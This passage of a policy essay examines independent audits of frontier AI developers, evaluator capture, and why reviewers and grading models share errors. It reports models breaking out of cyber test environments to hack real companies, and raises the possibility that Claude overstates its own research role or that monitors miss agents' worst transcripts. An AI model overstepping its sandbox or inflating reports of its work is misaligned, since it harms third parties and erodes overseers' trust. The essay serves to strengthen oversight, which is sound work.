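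Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits starting in 2028. A year is too long to wait between tests of individual models, but it is a sensible interval for checking procedures, such as whether reviewers can actually delay a release.

Two California bills focus on the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have allowed the state to approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. These bodies might have competed for developers' business by being lenient, so the scheme would have depended heavily on the state withdrawing approval from bad ones. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration makes auditors easier to identify and complain about, but it doesn't give them access to developers' systems or records.

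State rules may not last either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators." RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that the accord has no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews. A company could apparently meet this pledge by hiring a consultant, choosing the questions and keeping the answers private. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

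Under Anthropic's own, more specific independence test, evaluators shouldn't "hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially or operationally. METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI developers, and it disclosed that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time of its November report.

Developers give METR free use of their models. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI, less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August it had raised in six months. Money from developers is therefore unlikely to sway METR much. Operational dependence is harder to rule out, because METR can't do its most valuable work unless a developer gives it access.

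### Audits with graded levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors examine a developer as a whole organization, not just its individual models, and have deep, secure and timely access to its information. The paper also discusses alternatives to the "auditee pays" model, in which the company under audit pays the auditor.

The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. At the lower levels, an auditor might accept the developer's test results after checking that they are consistent. At the upper levels, she would need a way to detect whether the developer had hidden worse results.

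Levels like these would help readers interpret current practice. METR's lightweight October review and its 11-week investigation both appear on its website as outside assessments of Anthropic, but the second deserves far more weight. With a common scale, readers could see that without studying the terms of access.

The scale could also mislead people, because developers would be tempted to advertise a high level of assurance as a safety rating. The level would only show how good the auditor's evidence was, and an auditor could have good evidence that a model is dangerous. A better audit also does not ensure that anybody acts on its findings, which was the main problem at Silicon Valley Bank.

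### Capture by the companies under review

Critics worry that evaluators will become too close to the companies they review. Gyges quotes METR's admission that a number of its people are socially close to staff at AI developers, and that it shares a research center with some of the developers' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, is married to Paul Christiano, who was on OpenAI's board by November. It is unclear whether he had joined by the time of the investigation. These ties don't show that METR's findings were wrong, but bank supervisors wouldn't normally accept them.

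Job offers also create conflicts of interest. One author of METR's November report received an offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require staff who receive such an offer to withdraw from the work. The rule is good, but it doesn't cover an evaluator who only hopes for an offer.

METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, and a fully captured reviewer would be unlikely to tell the public that the company had failed to support its conclusion. But even when criticizing Anthropic, METR has repeatedly agreed that the overall risk was low, which is the conclusion Anthropic cares about most, though METR may simply have been right.

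A developer that chooses its own evaluator could bias the review even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose five equally skilled evaluators would put the chance that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold at 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, for an average of 50%. If the developer knows their general outlook and invites the most optimistic one, the public will read an honest estimate of 20%. Tighter rules on evaluators owning shares in the developer or having friends there wouldn't correct this bias, but having someone else choose the evaluator would.

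Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial solution because it can request an outside review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report. Another partial solution is to review several companies at once. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication. METR called this an improvement over earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

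### Too few experts and too many secrets

Six outside researchers are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the teams of examiners at large banks. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Federal Reserve used about 85 part-time reviewers to validate its stress-test models, and they still ran out of time.

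A small team can still find important faults. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Six people working 50 weeks a year could complete 100 exercises of that length if they did nothing else. They could provide good evidence that particular safeguards fail, but not that untested safeguards work. METR's new funding may allow it to hire more people, although it competes for them with companies that can offer valuable shares.

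Using more evaluators also increases the number of people who could leak secrets or have them stolen. The most serious loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

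The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send model weights to every evaluator, but a weak reason to refuse access altogether. Evaluators who work on the developer's hardware can test a model without taking a copy, so they add about as much risk of theft as a few extra employees. They can still remember what they have read, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because METR's staff may also work with competitors. The companies have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but each developer would then need its own team from an already small pool of experts.

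## When separate reviewers miss the same fault

Extra evaluators spread a developer's secrets more widely and take up scarce experts' time, so they are worth having only if they find faults that the existing ones miss. Even completely honest reviewers may fail to do this. Suppose two outside firms, neither of which owns shares in the developer, test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. If both use the same set of questions, and it leaves out one dangerous technique, both will miss it.

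Reviewers can be independent in two ways. A reviewer may have no stake in the answer, and two reviewers may make different errors. Bank supervisors built their regime mainly for the first kind, but they touched on the second in the 2011 guidance. In the version the FDIC adopted, they told banks to consider their models' combined risk, because shared assumptions, data or methods could affect several models at once. The Federal Reserve kept this warning almost unchanged in 2026. It applies equally well to the people who check the models.

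### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose one reviewer misses a fault with probability p and another misses it with probability q. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0 and only the first term remains. If both reviewers always miss the same faults, r is 1. The second term is the covariance of the misses, which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations.

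**Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults**

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of faults that both reviewers miss. The effect is larger for better reviewers. If each misses only 1% of faults, a correlation of 0.1 makes them about 11 times as likely to miss the same fault as they would be with no correlation.

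A mediocre second reviewer who works differently from the first can be more useful than an excellent one who works the same way. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of faults. If the second also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the two together miss 5.5% of faults. If the second instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, together they miss only 3%.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they share a blind spot. Suppose the usual tests can't detect 5% of faults, and each reviewer misses a random 5% of the rest. One reviewer misses nearly 10% of all faults, two together miss 5.2%, and ten together still miss 5%.

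### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version and taking a majority vote on the outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

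Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

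Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Separating the teams geographically didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one California program failed on the same 323. The California program failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs overall, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

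Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs rounded their numbers, so it gave wrong results in borderline cases. Other programmers forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which suggests that the difficulty of the problem caused many of the shared mistakes.

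A second program was still useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while an average pair failed together on about 13. Comparing the outputs of two programs would therefore have revealed most failures. But if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have been far too confident.

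The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment is still good evidence that people can make the same mistakes without talking to each other or having any reason to favor a particular answer. The question has become practical again because language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

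### Mortgage ratings that relied on similar assumptions

Before 2008, investors often relied on ratings from more than one agency when they bought securities backed by US mortgages. The agencies were separate companies, but their models shared the assumption that mortgages in different parts of the country would rarely default together. The agencies based this assumption largely on data from decades in which house prices hadn't fallen nationwide.

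The simple Gaussian copula described earlier shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose 3% of mortgages default in an average year, and a security loses money only if more than 20% default. This happens about once in 3,200 years if the correlation between borrowers' fortunes is 0.10, but about once in 170 years if it is 0.20. Two agencies that both assume 0.10 will agree that the security is extremely safe, and investors will learn almost nothing from the second rating about whether 0.10 is right.

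The ratings are less clear evidence of correlated error than the radar programs, because the companies that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. Each agency had a reason to prefer assumptions that pleased its customers, so the agencies lacked both kinds of independence. Having investors pay for the ratings would have removed that conflict of interest, but honest agencies could still have relied on the same few decades of house prices.

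### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

AI developers increasingly use language models to grade other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

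Using models from different companies helped less than one might hope. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more there, as pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. On the other leaderboard, accuracy added five points, a shared company about seven and a shared architecture about eight. A developer that replaces its grader with an equally good model from a competitor may therefore gain little diversity.

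The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula, but it does affect grading directly. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the grader would get 100 of those 200 wrong too. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 100, the grader will approve 60 wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 33.

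Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as graders. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The second error is a problem for safety testing because a weak grader may mark a correct but dangerous answer as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured similarity more carefully in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that their errors are related. A standard measure subtracts this expected agreement from the actual agreement and divides by the largest value that difference could take. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions,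 the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For reviewers with equal miss rates, this measure is the same as r. Goel and colleagues refined it to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

They then had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were also more accurate, but the correlation remained for every grader after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

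Goel and colleagues also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. The models in both studies are weak by the standards of late 2026, but newer evidence fits the trend. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

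However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting discarded some of these correct answers because a wrong majority overruled a correct minority. If any disagreement had sent a question to a human expert, at most 1.6% of the questions could have escaped review with every model wrong. The expert might have had a lot to read, since one weak model can trigger a review, but the extra work could be worthwhile for a question about dangerous capabilities.

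### One contractor and four AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all hired Irregular, an Israeli security company, to test their models' hacking skills. All four later acknowledged that models had broken into real systems during those tests, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. These incidents are separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

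*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, describes a test in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers accidentally chose a name that matched a real domain, and the test environment had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a few they attacked the real site.

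Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company noticed the open connection until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started that review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

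Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that an Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue." In Google's case, a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told Google at the end of July, and Google disclosed it only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure because they caused no harm.

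Irregular argued that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and so were not materially separate incidents. A critic quoted in The Record replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The critic is right about the harm, since several organizations suffered intrusions. Irregular's explanation also seems too narrow, because Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The unlucky company name therefore can't explain them all, although the open internet connection can.

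Nobody had an obvious reason to want the connection open, so conflicts of interest don't explain this failure well. The four developers relied on the same contractor's environment, and in Anthropic's case both the company and the contractor wrongly believed the connection was closed. The fault was also hard to spot in the records. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, so a reviewer picking transcripts at random would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. An engineer who tried to open an outside website from the test environment might have found the fault in a minute, because that check doesn't depend on a model misbehaving.

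Hiring a different contractor for each developer is not necessarily better. Suppose each contractor independently has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. With four separate contractors, the chance that at least one developer has a faulty test is 34%, but the chance that all four do is only 0.01%. With one shared contractor, both chances are 10%. The average number of faulty tests is the same, and a shared contractor can fix a fault for everyone at once. The case for separate contractors is stronger when the fault makes models look safe, because if all the developers get the same false result, none of them has a reason to doubt it.

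Irregular responded partly by setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about security and containment. The team should help if it runs different checks from its colleagues, but its members will probably share much of their colleagues' training and information. Anthropic plans to check its contractors more rigorously, which would add a second organization's review to the internal team's.

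### Anthropic's models rate their own share of the research

Anthropic published an index in September 2026 of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This level accounted for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

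Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude was in effect grading itself. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might give itself credit for a decision a researcher made in an unrecorded conversation. If Claude writes a summary that exaggerates Claude's role in a project, another copy of Claude may be more likely than a person to believe it.

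A modest error rate could change the result noticeably. Suppose Claude leads 20% of tasks, and the rating model correctly counts 95% of those but also wrongly counts 10% of the other tasks. The index would then be 27%.

But an error of that size couldn't have been constant. If the rating model had wrongly counted 10% of other tasks in February too, the index would have been about 10% that month instead of less than 1%. Claude's role therefore almost certainly grew, unless the rating model or the records changed a lot in between. The exact level is less certain, but Anthropic could check it by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on a figure of 26% would be about four percentage points.

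The same concern applies to monitoring. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. If the monitoring models share a blind spot with the agents, the worst cases may never be among the 50. People could look for such cases by reading a sample of unflagged transcripts, as banks do with transactions that their anti-money-laundering models didn't flag.

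### Ways to make reviewers' errors differ

These cases suggest several rules for organizing reviews, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

**Rules for avoiding correlated failure**

| Reviewers should have | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Different data | Strong in logic, since nobody can find a fault that the data hide. The mortgage ratings fit, but incentives were also bad |
| Different methods | Indirect. Knight and Leveson showed that separate work isn't enough, but didn't test assigning people different methods |
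| Different staff | Mixed. A second program caught most failures, but people at different universities still made the same mistakes |
| Different funding | Good evidence that incentives distort models, but little reason to expect fewer honest mistakes in common |
| Different grading models | Direct evidence from Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, though changing the company may help only slightly |
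| Findings on record before they share them | Plausible, but none of these studies tests it. The programmers didn't confer and still shared many faults |

A developer that can make only one of these changes should probably start with the data or the method. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make backup systems fail differently. A developer could similarly list what its reviewers share, such as a test environment, a set of questions or a grading model, and ask what would happen if each were wrong. For grading models, it should measure how similar their errors are on questions with known answers instead of assuming that different brands make different errors.

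Using different methods also has drawbacks. If one reviewer tests a model with hacking tasks and another interviews the engineers, their findings will be hard to compare, and a manager may dismiss those from the less familiar method. Reviewers who use the same method can reproduce each other's results, which helps catch careless mistakes. A developer might therefore repeat its most important test exactly and spend the rest of the budget on different ones.

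Recording findings before sharing them takes little effort, so it is worth doing even without direct evidence that it helps. A reviewer who has read a colleague's report may look in the same places and adopt the same view of what matters. Separate records also let the developer estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 faults and the other finds 50, with 40 in common, so they have found 70 in total. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all faults, there are 75 in total, including five that neither reviewer found.

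This estimate assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of only about 0.4, the same records could come from a system with 100 faults, of which 30 would remain instead of five. The developer should therefore treat five as a minimum. To measure the correlation, it could plant known faults in a copy of the system and count how many both reviewers miss, although planted faults may be easier to find than ones nobody has thought of.
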